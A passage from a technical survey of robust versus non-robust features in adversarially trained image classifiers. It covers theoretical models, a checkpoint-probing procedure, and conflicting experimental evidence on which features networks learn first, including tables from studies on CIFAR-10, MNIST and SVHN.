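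$$\Pr_{\mathcal D_{NR}}\big[\arg\max_i F_i(X_f)\ne y\big]=o(1),\qquad \Pr_{\mathcal D}\big[\arg\max_i F_i(X+\Delta)\ne y\big]=1-o(1),$$

where $o(1)$ is a quantity that shrinks to zero as $d$ grows. The network classifies the non-robust probe set and ordinary test images almost perfectly, and fails on almost every attacked image. The attack $\Delta$ replaces $v_y$ with another class's non-robust feature and leaves the robust patches alone. An attacker can construct it without knowing the network's weights, which may help explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another.

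For adversarial training they prove that

$$\Pr_{\mathcal D_{R}}\big[\arg\max_i F_i(X_f)\ne y\big]=o(1),\qquad \Pr_{\mathcal D}\big[\exists\,\Delta:\ \lVert\Delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon,\ \arg\max_i F_i(X+\Delta)\ne y\big]=o(1).$$

This network classifies the robust probe set almost perfectly, and hardly any test image has a permitted perturbation that changes its answer.

Each theorem gives the accuracy on only one probe set, so Li and Li do not prove that a standard-trained network scores badly on the robust set, or that an adversarially trained one scores badly on the non-robust set. They do prove that one kind of feature dominates the weights, which after training are approximately $w_{i,r}\approx A_{i,r}u_i+B_{i,r}v_i$. After standard training, the largest $B$ is of order $\log d$, while the largest $A$ is at most of order $1/\sqrt d$, apart from logarithmic factors. After adversarial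 training, the largest $A$ is of order $\log d$, and the largest $B$ is at most of order $1/d^{c_0}$ for a constant $c_0$ between 0 and 1.

### Why the non-robust coefficient grows first

Early in training the outputs are small, and the loss pushes all the correct-class filters with about the same force. With $q=3$, each update then has the form

$$A\leftarrow A+c\,S_R\,A^{2},\qquad B\leftarrow B+c\,S_{NR}\,B^{2},\qquad S_R=\sum_{p\in\mathcal J_R}\alpha_p^{3},\quad S_{NR}=\sum_{p\in\mathcal J_{NR}}\beta_p^{3},$$

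where $c$ depends on the learning rate. Because the growth depends on the square of the coefficient, a coefficient that is already larger grows disproportionately faster.

In their simulation, Li and Li used two classes and 16 patches, with one robust patch of strength 2 and 15 non-robust patches of strength 1. The growth factors are therefore $S_R=2^3=8$ and $S_{NR}=15\times 1^3=15$. If one treats the updates as continuous in time, the solutions are

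$$\frac1{A(t)}=\frac1{A(0)}-8ct,\qquad \frac1{B(t)}=\frac1{B(0)}-15ct.$$

The formula for $B$ goes to infinity at $t^*=1/(15\,c\,B(0))$. If both coefficients start at the same value, then at that moment

$$A(t^*)=\frac{A(0)}{1-8/15}=\frac{15}{7}A(0)\approx 2.1\,A(0).$$

The robust coefficient $A$ has only about doubled when the non-robust coefficient $B$ starts growing rapidly. In the actual network $B$ does not become infinite, because the activation is linear above $\varrho=1$. With 100 filters per class and starting weights of standard deviation 0.01, the largest starting coefficient is typically about 0.025, and $A$ grows from there to only about 0.05 by the time $B$ reaches 1. Soon afterwards the network classifies the training images confidently using non-robust features, so the gradient of the loss becomes small and both coefficients nearly stop growing.

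Noise could also lower the robust probe score as $B$ grows past 1, even if $A$ stays the same. When $B$ reaches 1, the robust patch gives the best filter for $u_y$ an input of about $2\times0.05=0.1$. The noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, gives the best non-robust filter inputs of about the same size in each of the 16 patches, and its effect increases as $B$ grows further.

### What an attack changes

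Adversarial training reduces the growth factors. If the attack removes a fraction $\rho_A$ of the robust feature's strength and $\rho_B$ of the non-robust feature's, they become approximately

$$8\,(1-\rho_A)^3\qquad\text{and}\qquad 15\,(1-\rho_B)^3 .$$

The attack in the theory is a single gradient step with step size $\tilde\eta$, clipped at $\epsilon$. Its size depends on the network's coefficients, so it does almost nothing at first, and training proceeds much as it would on clean images. In the simulation, $\tilde\eta=1000$ and $\epsilon=1.2$. If one filter dominates, the formula for the perturbation gives $\rho_B\approx 1000\,B^3$, so the attack cancels the non-robust feature once $B$ reaches about 0.1, and that feature's growth factor falls from 15 to zero. The attack can remove at most $1.2/2=0.6$ of the robust feature, so the robust feature's growth factor never falls below $8\times0.4^3=0.512$.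 The robust coefficient keeps growing, though possibly much more slowly, and eventually overtakes the non-robust one.

In the simulation, the non-robust correlation dominated throughout standard training. Under adversarial training, the network at first learned mainly non-robust features and reached perfect accuracy on clean test images, while its robust accuracy stayed at zero. Near epoch 150 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), the growth of the non-robust correlation slowed, and the robust correlation and robust accuracy began to rise. Li and Li measured robust accuracy with a multi-step attack, which is stronger than the one-step attack they used in training.

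In this experiment, they measured the correlations between weights and features. They used feature learning accuracy only on real images, so the simulation supports the growth equations but does not test whether the accuracy score tracks the coefficients. Because the score depends on a ranking, it could reach 100% long before a coefficient becomes large.

### How much depends on the data model

The order in which the coefficients grow follows from the assumption that non-robust patches are numerous enough to outweigh their weakness, and the simulation only just satisfies this assumption. With two robust patches and 14 non-robust ones, the growth factors would be 16 and 14, and the robust coefficient would become large first if both started equal. Raising the activation's exponent from 3 to 4 would have a similar effect, since the factors would be $2^4=16$ and 15. Even with the simulation's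 factors of 8 and 15, the robust coefficient would become large first if it started more than $15/8\approx1.9$ times as large as the non-robust one, although this is unlikely when each starting value is the largest of 100 random draws. The theory explains how standard training can favour non-robust features, but whether it does so on photographs depends on their statistics.

The probe sets are exact because the features in the model are orthogonal. In photographs, features share pixels, and a network may also hold them in superposition. For that case, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* suggests that an attack that flips a non-robust feature raises the loss directly, and that non-robust features also tend to interfere harmfully with others. The paper reports a mean total interference between 0 and 2 for non-robust features, compared with about −1 for the features that adversarially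 trained models keep. If this is right, a network may drop a non-robust feature partly because of the other features it represents, which cannot happen when all the features are orthogonal.

Li and Li prove their results for a network with one layer of trainable filters and a one-step attack, and leave deep networks and multi-step attacks to future work. Later research has applied the same kind of patch model to other training methods. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses it to study why a highly robust teacher network can fail to make a student network robust.

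### Feature purification

Other theories assume different data and lead to different interpretations of a probe score. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, argue that standard training already learns most of each robust feature, and that adversarial training removes a small contaminating part. (Yuanzhi Li also co-wrote the patch theory.) In their model an input is $x=\mathbf Mz+\xi$, where the $d$ columns $\mathbf M_1,\dots,\mathbf M_d$ are orthogonal features, only about $k$ entries of $z$ are nonzero, and $\xi$ is noise. The label is the sign of a weighted sum $\langle w^\star,z\rangle$, whose weights are all similar in size. Here $k$ is the number of features in an input, not the number of classes.

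They prove that after standard training many neurons have approximately the form

$$w_i\approx \Theta(1)\,\mathbf M_j+\sum_{j'\ne j}\Theta\!\left(\frac kd\right)w^\star_{j'}\,\mathbf M_{j'} ,$$

where $\Theta$ hides constant factors. The first term is a robust feature. The second, which they call a dense mixture, contains a little of every other feature. It accumulates because each gradient step favours directions that correlate with the label, and the weighted sum of all the features is such a direction. It hardly affects the output on natural inputs, which contain few features at a time, so standard training has no reason to remove it.

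A simplified example shows why the mixture is dangerous. Let $d=10{,}000$, let an input contain 25 features of strength $\pm0.2$, and let the label be the sign of their sum. The input has length 1 and the sum is typically about 1 in size. Give the network one neuron per feature, with weight 1 on its own feature and 0.0025 on each of the others. A neuron passes on its input if the size exceeds 0.1 and otherwise outputs zero, and the network adds up the outputs. Now perturb the input by a total length of 0.2, spread evenly over all 10,000 features against the correct label. Each feature changes by only 0.002, but each neuron's input changes by

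$$0.002+9{,}999\times0.0025\times0.002\approx0.052 .$$

The change adds up to 1.3 over the 25 active neurons, which is usually enough to reverse the sign. Without the mixture, the total would be $25\times0.002=0.05$.

In the theory, adversarial training changes a standard-trained network's weights by only a vanishing fraction of their size, yet makes the network robust to every perturbation within the radius. Allen-Zhu and Li also compared the weights of AlexNet and ResNet-34 before and after adversarial training on CIFAR-10. For ResNet-34, robust accuracy rose from 0% to over 42%, while most neurons' weights stayed strongly correlated with their earlier values. This supports the claim that the changes are small when training begins from a standard-trained network, though training from random weights could take a different path.

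If the purification account is right, a standard-trained network should score well on a robust probe set, because it has already learned the main part of each feature. The robust score might also rise early, since in this theory neurons align with individual features before the mixtures become important. However, an exact non-robust probe set could miss the network's vulnerability. In the example, a probe image containing only the perturbation would give each neuron an input of 0.052, below its threshold of 0.1, so the network would output zero. The same perturbation reverses the answer on an ordinary input because 25 neurons are already active.

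### Feature averaging

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe a case where the non-robust feature is a combination of robust ones. Their inputs form $k$ clusters whose centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are orthogonal and have length $\sqrt d$, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. A robust network could assign a separate neuron to each cluster. They prove that gradient descent instead makes every neuron for a class approximate a multiple of the average of that class's centres. The resulting network classifies clean inputs almost perfectly but fails under perturbations of length about $\sqrt{d/k}$, while a robust solution withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$.

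The synthetic dataset has ten clusters, five per class, and $d=3072$. Ignoring noise, a perturbation of length $\sqrt{3072/10}\approx17.5$ is enough to change the averaging network's prediction. The cluster centres are about 78 apart, so a network that separated them well could withstand perturbations of length nearly 39.

Finer labels can prevent the averaging. When the network is trained to predict the cluster, gradient descent aligns each neuron with one cluster centre, and the resulting two-class classifier has a robust radius within a constant factor of the best possible. The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 by merging the ten classes into two groups of five. ResNet-18 networks trained on the ten original labels were more robust on the two-group task than those trained on the group labels. Their direct evidence of averaging on CIFAR-10 is narrower, because they trained only the last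 two layers on top of a pretrained network and used class averages as the features.

On this data, the robust score would not distinguish the averaging network from a network with a separate neuron for each cluster. Both correctly classify a robust probe image containing one cluster centre. The averaging network does so because the image correlates positively with the average for its class, even though the network has not learned to recognise any individual cluster.

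The non-robust set can distinguish the two networks. Suppose inversion starts from $\mu_6$, in the negative class, and matches the averaging network's representation of $\mu_1$, in the positive class. Ignoring noise and the flat part of the activation, the smallest sufficient change adds $0.2\mu_j$ for each of the five positive clusters and subtracts the same amount for each negative one. The result still contains $0.8\mu_6$, so the network with separate neurons labels it negative, while the averaging network labels it positive. If the start image comes from the target's own class, both networks give the right label. With random starts, the averaging network would score 100% and the network with separate neurons about 50%, which is chance for two classes. But inversion only adds and subtracts small amounts of the same cluster centres that make up the robust set, so the images contain no separate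 non-robust feature.

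## Measuring a training run on real images

Photographs have no known feature vectors, so an experimenter cannot compare a probe score with coefficients in the weights, as one can in the patch model. The experimenter must instead test checkpoints from the same training run with the two inverted probe sets, the ordinary test images, and an attack.

### The checkpoint procedure

1. Build the robust and the non-robust probe set and fix both before the run begins. Take the reference encoders from separate runs.
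2. Score each set with an untrained network and with its own reference network. These two scores give a floor and a ceiling.
3. Start training. Save a checkpoint before the first update, many in the first few epochs, and several after each change of the learning rate (the size of the training steps).
4. Measure each checkpoint's accuracy on both probe sets and on the ordinary test images.
5. Attack the test images at each checkpoint, using several radii.
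6. Repeat the run with different random seeds, which change the starting weights and the order of the training images.
7. Plot every score against the epoch and, separately, against test accuracy.

Fixing the sets in advance stops the experimenter from trying several versions and keeping the one with the tidiest curves. The scoring in step 4 must leave the network unchanged. Many image classifiers have batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations by their mean and variance. If these layers recompute the mean and variance on probe images, the network partly adapts to the probe set, so the experimenter should use the values stored during training.

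The early checkpoints matter because networks change fastest at the start. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) lists several events that earlier studies placed in the first iterations or epochs, such as gradient descent moving into a small subspace of the possible weights. A simple schedule saves after 10, 20, 40 updates and so on, doubling each time. With batches of 128 images, 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 take about 78,000 updates, so this schedule requires only 13 checkpoints before the final one.

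Robust accuracy alone is hard to interpret early in a run, because a network can't resist an attack on an image that it already gets wrong. The attack success rate avoids this problem. It is the share of correctly classified images for which the attack changes the answer, and the two quantities are related by

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\text{test accuracy}\times(1-\text{attack success rate}).$$

If the attack success rate stays at 50% while test accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, robust accuracy rises from 30% to 40%, even though the network is no harder to attack.

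In step 7, the plot against test accuracy makes runs with different learning rates easier to compare, because they reach the same accuracy at different epochs. Only the plot against epochs separates checkpoints from late in training, when test accuracy hardly changes but the features may still be changing.

To compare the two probe curves, one also has to allow for the sets being unequally hard. If $s(t)$ is the score at time $t$, a rescaled score is

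$$\tilde s(t)=\frac{s(t)-s_{\text{floor}}}{s_{\text{ceiling}}-s_{\text{floor}}}.$$

One can count each kind of feature as learned from the first checkpoint after which $\tilde s$ stays above one half. The threshold is arbitrary, so the order in which the features are learned should also hold at, say, one quarter and three quarters.

### Scores on three image datasets

Li and Li tracked both probe scores on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They trained a ResNet-18 on MNIST, with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.3 for the adversarial version, and a WideResNet-34-10 on the other two, with a radius of 8/255. They give the length of training as 30 iterations for MNIST and 200 for the others. These are almost certainly epochs, since 200 updates with batches of 128 would cover only about half of the CIFAR-10 training images. Their appendix lists one set of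 results for each network, in per cent:

| Dataset | Training | Test accuracy | Robust accuracy | Non-robust probe set | Robust probe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.56 | 0.04 | 88.11 | 44.61 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 99.41 | 94.43 | 39.49 | 69.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 95.74 | 0.00 | 91.79 | 61.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 86.28 | 45.13 | 10.88 | 67.88 |
| SVHN | Standard | 96.84 | 0.16 | 73.91 | 65.38 |
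| SVHN | Adversarial | 91.99 | 58.55 | 35.50 | 77.04 |

On every dataset, the standard-trained network scores higher on the non-robust set and the adversarially trained network scores higher on the robust set. Li and Li conclude that networks mainly learn non-robust features under standard training, and that adversarial training suppresses these and strengthens robust ones.

The evidence that adversarial training suppresses non-robust features is much stronger than the evidence that it strengthens robust ones. On CIFAR-10, it lowers the non-robust score by 81 points and raises the robust score by only 7. The standard-trained network already classifies most of the robust images that the adversarially trained network can. With 10% as the floor and the adversarially trained network's score as the ceiling, the rescaled robust score after standard training is 89% on CIFAR-10, 83% on SVHN and 58%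 on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 and SVHN values fit the feature purification account, in which standard training learns the main part of each robust feature, but they would also fit a robust set that contains some non-robust features.

The gap between the two columns is harder to interpret. A standard-trained network scores 30 points higher on the CIFAR-10 non-robust set than on the robust one, but the robust images may be harder to classify. The adversarially trained network gets 86.28% of ordinary test images right but only 67.88% of the robust images. Li and Li do not report how the reference networks score on their own sets, so we can't tell from the tables how much of the gap comes from the images.

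The adversarially trained network scores 10.88% on the CIFAR-10 non-robust set, which is about chance. The corresponding scores on MNIST and SVHN are 39.49% and 35.50%, so their "non-robust" images must contain something an adversarially trained network can use.

Li and Li also do not give the number of seeds, error bars, checkpoint spacing or learning-rate schedule for these runs. Each row may therefore describe a single network, which matters most for SVHN, where the two scores after standard training differ by only 8.5 points. They discuss which curve is higher but do not report the epoch at which either one rises.

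They did use five seeds for a separate test on CIFAR-10, in which they used the two encoders to attack images. Each attack changed each pixel value by at most 8/255 to bring the image's representation close to that of a random image from another class. They then counted how often a different standard-trained network gave the intended class. For four pairs of classes, they report success rates of 54–80% with the standard encoder and 1–11% with the adversarially trained one. This agrees with the view that adversarial examples exploit non-robust features. But it gives little evidence of how much the network also uses robust features, because a change of 8/255 is too small to make a robust encoder represent one image like another.

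### The late stage of adversarial training

A single value per run can also hide a decline. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks well before training ends and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising, a pattern researchers call robust overfitting. The 45.13% for CIFAR-10 could have been measured before or after such a peak.

In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang link the decline in robust accuracy to a change in the features a network uses. They argue that features shared by several classes, such as the wheels of cars and trucks, are useful for robust classification. In their account, a network learns more of these features until its robust accuracy peaks, and relies more on features of single classes once robust overfitting begins.

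So in a probe experiment, how long the reference network was trained matters as well as how it was trained. A robust set built with a network saved at the peak may contain more shared features than one built with a network saved at the end of the same run. If the tested network is also moving from shared to class-specific features, its robust score could fall on the first set and hold steady on the second. Anyone who builds a robust set should record the reference network's epoch and its robust accuracy at that point.

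The scores may also fail to settle. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training* proves that if a classifier and an attacker take turns choosing their best reply to each other, the process may never converge, even for a linear classifier and a simple model of robust and non-robust features. Practical adversarial training takes small steps instead of best replies, so the proof does not directly apply. Still, measuring a probe score at a few closely spaced checkpoints near the end of training would show whether it is stable or whether the last value happened to be unusually high or low.

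### Conflicting evidence on which features come first

Li and Li's growth equations imply that standard training learns non-robust features first if enough patches contain them. Their results on real images show which kind of feature scores higher, but not which kind is learned first, since a network could learn robust features in the first epoch and still end with a higher non-robust score. Other researchers have measured the order more directly, and they disagree.

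Vikram Nitin (2021), in *SGD on Neural Networks learns Robust Features before Non-Robust*, reports that training can follow two pathways. (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is the usual training method, which computes each update from a small batch of images.) The pathway depends on the hyperparameters, which are settings the experimenter chooses, such as the learning rate. On one pathway, the network learns predictive robust features first and predictive non-robust features later. On the other, it largely skips the predictive non-robust features and soon overfits the training images. If this is correct, networks don't always learn features in the same order under standard training, and a result from one set of hyperparameters may not hold for another.

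Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2021), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, also conclude that networks learn mainly robust features first. For their most direct evidence, they took images of one class from a robust set and added the non-robust features of another class. They trained a network on these images and tracked how often its predictions matched each kind of feature. Agreement with the robust features rose to about 80% in the first few epochs and then fell sharply, while agreement with the non-robust features rose slowly and eventually overtook it. When they removed batch normalisation, the network's predictions followed the robust features throughout training.

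This experiment shows the order in which a network learned robust and non-robust features, but the training data were artificial. The experimenters chose the strength of the non-robust features, and stronger ones might have dominated earlier. In ordinary photographs, the two kinds of feature also agree on the label, so training does not push a network to drop one when it learns the other.

For ordinary training data, Benz and colleagues used a different measure. They compared the gradient of the loss $\ell$ with respect to the image before and after adding random noise $\nu$:

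$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\nabla \ell(x,y)\cdot\nabla \ell(x+\nu,y)}{\lVert\nabla \ell(x,y)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla \ell(x+\nu,y)\rVert}\right].$$

A value near 1 means the network behaves almost linearly around the image, which tends to go with robustness. The value fell during standard training, which Benz and colleagues interpreted as a shift from robust to non-robust features. However, they point out that the measure does not depend on whether the features predict the label. When they trained a network on randomly relabelled adversarial images, the value rose during roughly the first 25 epochs, while accuracy was still at chance. A high value early in training can therefore mean the network has learned little, rather than that it has learned robust features.

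Wang and Horne (2020), in *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement and the Relationship Between Low- and High-Dimensional Adversarial Attacks*, tracked the attack success rate instead. They trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and attacked it with $\ell_\infty$ radii of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. They measured the success rate every 625 updates (0.8 epochs) until the fourth epoch, and every four epochs after that. It rose slightly as test accuracy went from about 60% to 80%, then fluctuated around a constant level. The success rate of attacks that rotate or shift the image showed no such rise.

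They conclude both that a network starts to rely heavily on non-robust features at a certain stage of training and that it uses robust and non-robust features from the beginning. These conclusions are hard to combine, but the data fit a moderate version of both, in which some non-robust features are present at the first measurement and their influence grows for a few epochs. The data do not fit a long robust phase followed by a late switch to non-robust features, which would make the success rate climb near the end of the run.

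Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, argue against any trade-off between robust and non-robust features during training. They measured transferability, the rate at which adversarial examples made on one network also fool others. Earlier researchers had noticed that examples transfer better from a partly trained network, and attributed this to its more robust features. If so, a partly trained network should fool networks that rely on robust features better than those that rely on non-robust ones. Gubri and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and used its checkpoints to attack four networks, one trained on the robust set of Ilyas and colleagues and three on their non-robust and relabelled sets. Examples from the same epoch transferred best to all four networks.

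That epoch came just after a drop in the learning rate. Their schedule divided the rate by 10 at epochs 50 and 100, and transferability to each of ten ordinary networks peaked between epochs 51 and 55. When they moved the drop to another epoch, the peak moved with it, and with a constant rate there was no peak. Gubri and colleagues link the peak to the loss around the current weights, which flattens at the drop and then slowly sharpens.

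The evidence from Gubri and colleagues concerns the change from about epoch 50 to the end of training. The robust phase that Benz and colleagues describe lasts only a few epochs, and a network could pass through it long before epoch 50, so the two results are compatible. However, Gubri and colleagues do remove one argument for the robust-first view, because transferability can rise and fall without a change in the balance of features.

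### A failed reproduction

Wang and Horne also tried to repeat the experiments in which Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on constructed images. They succeeded with the robust set, where their ResNet-50 reached 84.75% accuracy on ordinary test images, close to the original 85.40%. They could not reach the published accuracy with the non-robust set, even after searching over several hyperparameters. They describe this set as adversarial examples with new labels, so the failure seems to concern a relabelled dataset and not the inverted one.

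Later experiments suggest an explanation: networks can learn from these images, but whether they do in a given run depends on the settings. Benz and colleagues did reproduce the result for random labels, but their network stayed at 10% accuracy for about 25 epochs before it began to learn, and this happened with several seeds. Without batch normalisation it never learned. Gubri and colleagues left the relabelled sets out of one experiment because training on them was unstable. This difficulty does not affect a probe set directly, because the tested network never trains on it. But it suggests that how fast networks learn non-robust features varies a lot with the training set-up, which could be one reason experiments disagree about the order in which networks learn features.

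### Sources of the disagreement

The studies use different measures, and these can give different dates for the same event. Suppose a made-up network separates two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, by the sign of

$$a(t)\,r+b(t)\,n,$$

where $r$ is a robust cue and $n$ a non-robust one. In an ordinary image, both cues equal the label. The weight $a$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first two epochs and then stays there, while $b$ grows by 0.1 per epoch. Noise hides any contribution below 0.1.

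An exact non-robust probe image contains only $n$, so the network classifies such images correctly from epoch 1, when $b$ reaches 0.1. An attack that reverses $n$ and leaves $r$ alone changes the output for a positive image from $a+b$ to $a-b$, and succeeds only after epoch 10, when $b$ exceeds 1. The network therefore appears to learn the non-robust feature nine epochs earlier when measured with the probe set than when measured with the attack.

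The start image can change when the score on an inverted probe set rises. If inversion starts from photographs of the other class and changes only $n$, the wrong robust cue remains, so the score rises only after epoch 10. If inversion starts from noise, the score can rise at epoch 1.

The result also depends on the attack radius. Some features count as robust under an attack at 1/255, but an encoder trained to resist 8/255 would mostly ignore them. If networks learn many such features early, the weaker attack will show a robust early phase, and probe sets built for 8/255 will not. Attacks at 8/255 are also too strong to show gradual change in a standard-trained network, whose robust accuracy at that radius ends at zero. An attack at 1/255 leaves more room to measure change. Benz and colleagues measured 36.37% robust accuracy at that radius for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with batch normalisation,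 and 49.33% without it.

The learning rate could change the real order as well as the measured one. In experiments by Benz and colleagues, a high initial rate of 0.5 made the network more linear around each image early in training and less linear at the end. The choice of optimiser can have a similar effect. *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization* (2024) analyses sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. The paper proves that, in a two-layer convolutional network, this method learns features at more even speeds than gradient descent does, especially early in training. More even speeds would make any order harder to detect.

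Checkpoint spacing limits what each study could detect. Wang and Horne took their first measurement during training after 0.8 epochs, and the rise they describe starts at 60% test accuracy. A robust phase that ended before then would not appear in their curve. With measurements only every four epochs, they might have missed a short phase.

The attack success rate can also rise for reasons other than new non-robust features. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2021), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, show that wrong labels in the training data are one cause of adversarial vulnerability. Networks tend to fit such labels late. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) illustrates this with a small example in which the network first learns an almost linear boundary between the classes, then more complex ones, and fits the wrong labels last. An increase in vulnerability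 near the end of training could therefore come from memorising wrong labels.

The same example does not necessarily favour the robust-first view, because robust features such as shapes are not necessarily simple. The faint pattern in the invented cat and aircraft images is non-robust, yet a network can detect it with a single weighted sum of the pixels. The outline of an ear is robust, but detecting it takes a more complex function because it can appear anywhere in the picture.

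### An experiment that could decide the order

An experiment could separate these explanations by applying all the measures to the same checkpoints. A small network such as ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 would be enough. The experimenter would build robust probe sets from encoders trained at radii of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, and two non-robust sets, one starting from photographs and the other from noise. All target and start images would come from the test set. At each checkpoint on the doubling schedule, the experimenter would score every set and run attacks at the same four radii.

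The training runs should vary the factors that could change the real order: the initial learning rate (two values), whether the rate later drops, and whether the network uses batch normalisation. This gives eight combinations, or 40 runs with five seeds each.

Another probe set would measure competition between robust and non-robust features. The experimenter could build images in which the two conflict, as Benz and colleagues did, but use them only for testing. The network would train on ordinary photographs, where both kinds of feature have their natural strength. At each checkpoint, the experimenter would measure how often the network's answers follow each kind, to see which has more influence. The experimenter would have to repeat this at several strengths of the added features, since a strong enough perturbation will always determine the answer.

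If networks learn robust features first, the rescaled robust score should pass one half before the non-robust score with both kinds of start image. The growth equations predict that the non-robust score will pass one half first. If the order changes with the radius of the reference encoder, the studies disagree mainly because they use different thresholds to separate robust from non-robust features. If the order changes with the learning rate or batch normalisation, that would support Nitin's claim that hyperparameters select the pathway, and researchers would have to specify the training settings when they say which features networks learn first.

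## Checking that each dataset holds only the features it is named for

An experiment can show whether a network learns robust or non-robust features first only if the robust probe sets contain no non-robust features and the non-robust sets contain no robust ones. Inversion cannot guarantee this. Researchers have objected to both names since 2019, and most of their objections include an experiment that a user can adapt to a new probe set.

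### Traces of robust features in relabelled images

Ilyas and colleagues attribute the accuracy of networks trained on relabelled adversarial images to non-robust features. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested whether robust features could explain part of that accuracy, since a small perturbation towards a new class might also weakly add that class's robust features.

He needed features whose robustness he could prove, so he used linear ones. For $f(x)=w^\top x$, the worst perturbation of $\ell_2$ length $\epsilon$ points directly along or against $w$, and

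$$\inf_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon} y\,w^\top(x+\delta)=y\,w^\top x-\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_2 .$$

A linear feature therefore stays useful under attack if its average agreement with the label exceeds $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$, which we can check without searching for the worst attack. Goh took the ten features of a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10, one per class, with $\epsilon=0.25$. On each relabelled set, he fitted a new linear classifier to the values of these ten features, and he tested it on real images. Training on the randomly relabelled set gave 23.5% accuracy, well above the 10% expected from guessing. Training on the fixed-rule set gave 6.81%.

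Goh compares these results with 88% and 44% for full networks, but the two baselines do not belong together. The 44% matches the 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues report for the fixed rule on CIFAR-10. Their CIFAR-10 figure for random labels is 63.3%, while 88% matches the 87.9% in the next column of their table, for Restricted ImageNet. Goh probably read the wrong column, although the 87.68% for the inverted non-robust set would also round to 88%. The correction makes the leakage look larger. If $a$ is the accuracy from robust features alone, $A$ the accuracy of the full network and $c$ the accuracy from guessing, a rough measure of the leaked share is

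$$\frac{a-c}{A-c}=\frac{23.5-10}{63.3-10}\approx 25\% ,$$

compared with 17% if $A$ is 88%. The measure is rough because accuracies from different features do not simply add up. Goh also calls his result a weak lower bound, since nonlinear robust features might reveal more leakage.

In a reply published with Goh's comment, Ilyas and colleagues call the concern valid and cite it as one of their main reasons for building the fixed-rule set. They illustrate the difference between random and fixed-rule labels with a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack that can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature is uncorrelated with the label before the attack. The attack moves every value 0.1 towards the new label, which raises the average of $y\,f(x)$ from 0 to 0.1. With the fixed rule, every cat has the label "dog" and a feature value of 0.9 after the attack, so the average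 is −0.9.

A classifier that uses only this feature would learn the right sign from the random set and then label every real cat and dog correctly, even though the trace was faint. It would learn the wrong sign from the fixed-rule set and get every real image wrong. This is why Goh's second result fell below chance. He concludes that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy from the fixed-rule set, and that the result for random labels needs more caution.

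Leakage this faint does little harm in a probe set, because the tested network never trains on it. A network that learned the feature from real images still labels a cat whose feature value is 0.9 as a cat. With random labels, that answer is right half the time, which is chance for two classes. Inverted sets carry a greater risk because inversion can move an image much farther than 0.1. Leaked robust features could explain why Li and Li's adversarially trained networks scored well above chance on the non-robust sets for MNIST and SVHN.

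### Patterns that carry both kinds of feature

Goh's test assumes that robust and non-robust features are separate, so that one kind can end up in the wrong dataset. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, argue that the two often respond to the same pattern. Some non-robust features may respond to dataset artefacts unrelated to the visible object. Others respond to a small part of the object, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, while a robust feature responds to the whole object.

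Suppose, for example, that a dog pattern has 100 small parts, each with strength 0.1 in its own direction, and an attacker may move the image by an $\ell_2$ length of 0.5. A feature that measures one part has the value 0.1 on dog images, and the attack can lower it to −0.4. A feature that combines all 100 parts equally, with a weight vector of length 1, has the value $\sqrt{100}\times0.1=1$, and the attack can lower it only to 0.5. The same pattern therefore supports one robust feature and 100 non-robust ones, and removing the non-robust ones from the image would also remove the pattern.

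A network can therefore score well on the robust probe without using a robust feature. If it uses only nine of the parts, its feature value is $\sqrt9\times0.1=0.3$, which the attack can reverse, but it would still label a robust probe image correctly because all nine parts are present.

To look for such overlap in real images, Springer and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each relabelled version of CIFAR-10, so that each network should have learned mainly non-robust features. They tested both networks on images made by inverting encoders trained at several $\ell_2$ radii, with target and start images from the CIFAR-10 test set. A radius of 0 means a standard encoder, so the resulting image set is non-robust. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

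| Training of the tested network | Real test images | Radius 0 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.1 | 58.3 | 79.9 | 75.1 | 69.2 | 56.3 |
| Adversarial, radius 1/2 | 86.5 | 9.93 | 18.2 | 70.5 | 86.5 | 70.0 |
| Random relabelling | 46.8 | 38.8 | 23.3 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.4 |
| Fixed-rule relabelling | 21.9 | 31.8 | 11.1 | 12.8 | 14.3 | 13.2 |

The network trained on random labels scores 21–23% on the robust sets, about twice chance. Leaked robust features could explain some of this, so Springer and colleagues use the fixed-rule network as a control. Any robust features it learned point to the wrong class and should push its score below chance, which is 10%. It scores 11.1–14.3%, a narrow margin above chance for single networks. The evidence is stronger on ImageNet-9, a 64-by-64-pixel version of Restricted ImageNet, where the fixed-rule network scores 21.8–24.4%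 on the robust sets, against about 11% for guessing.

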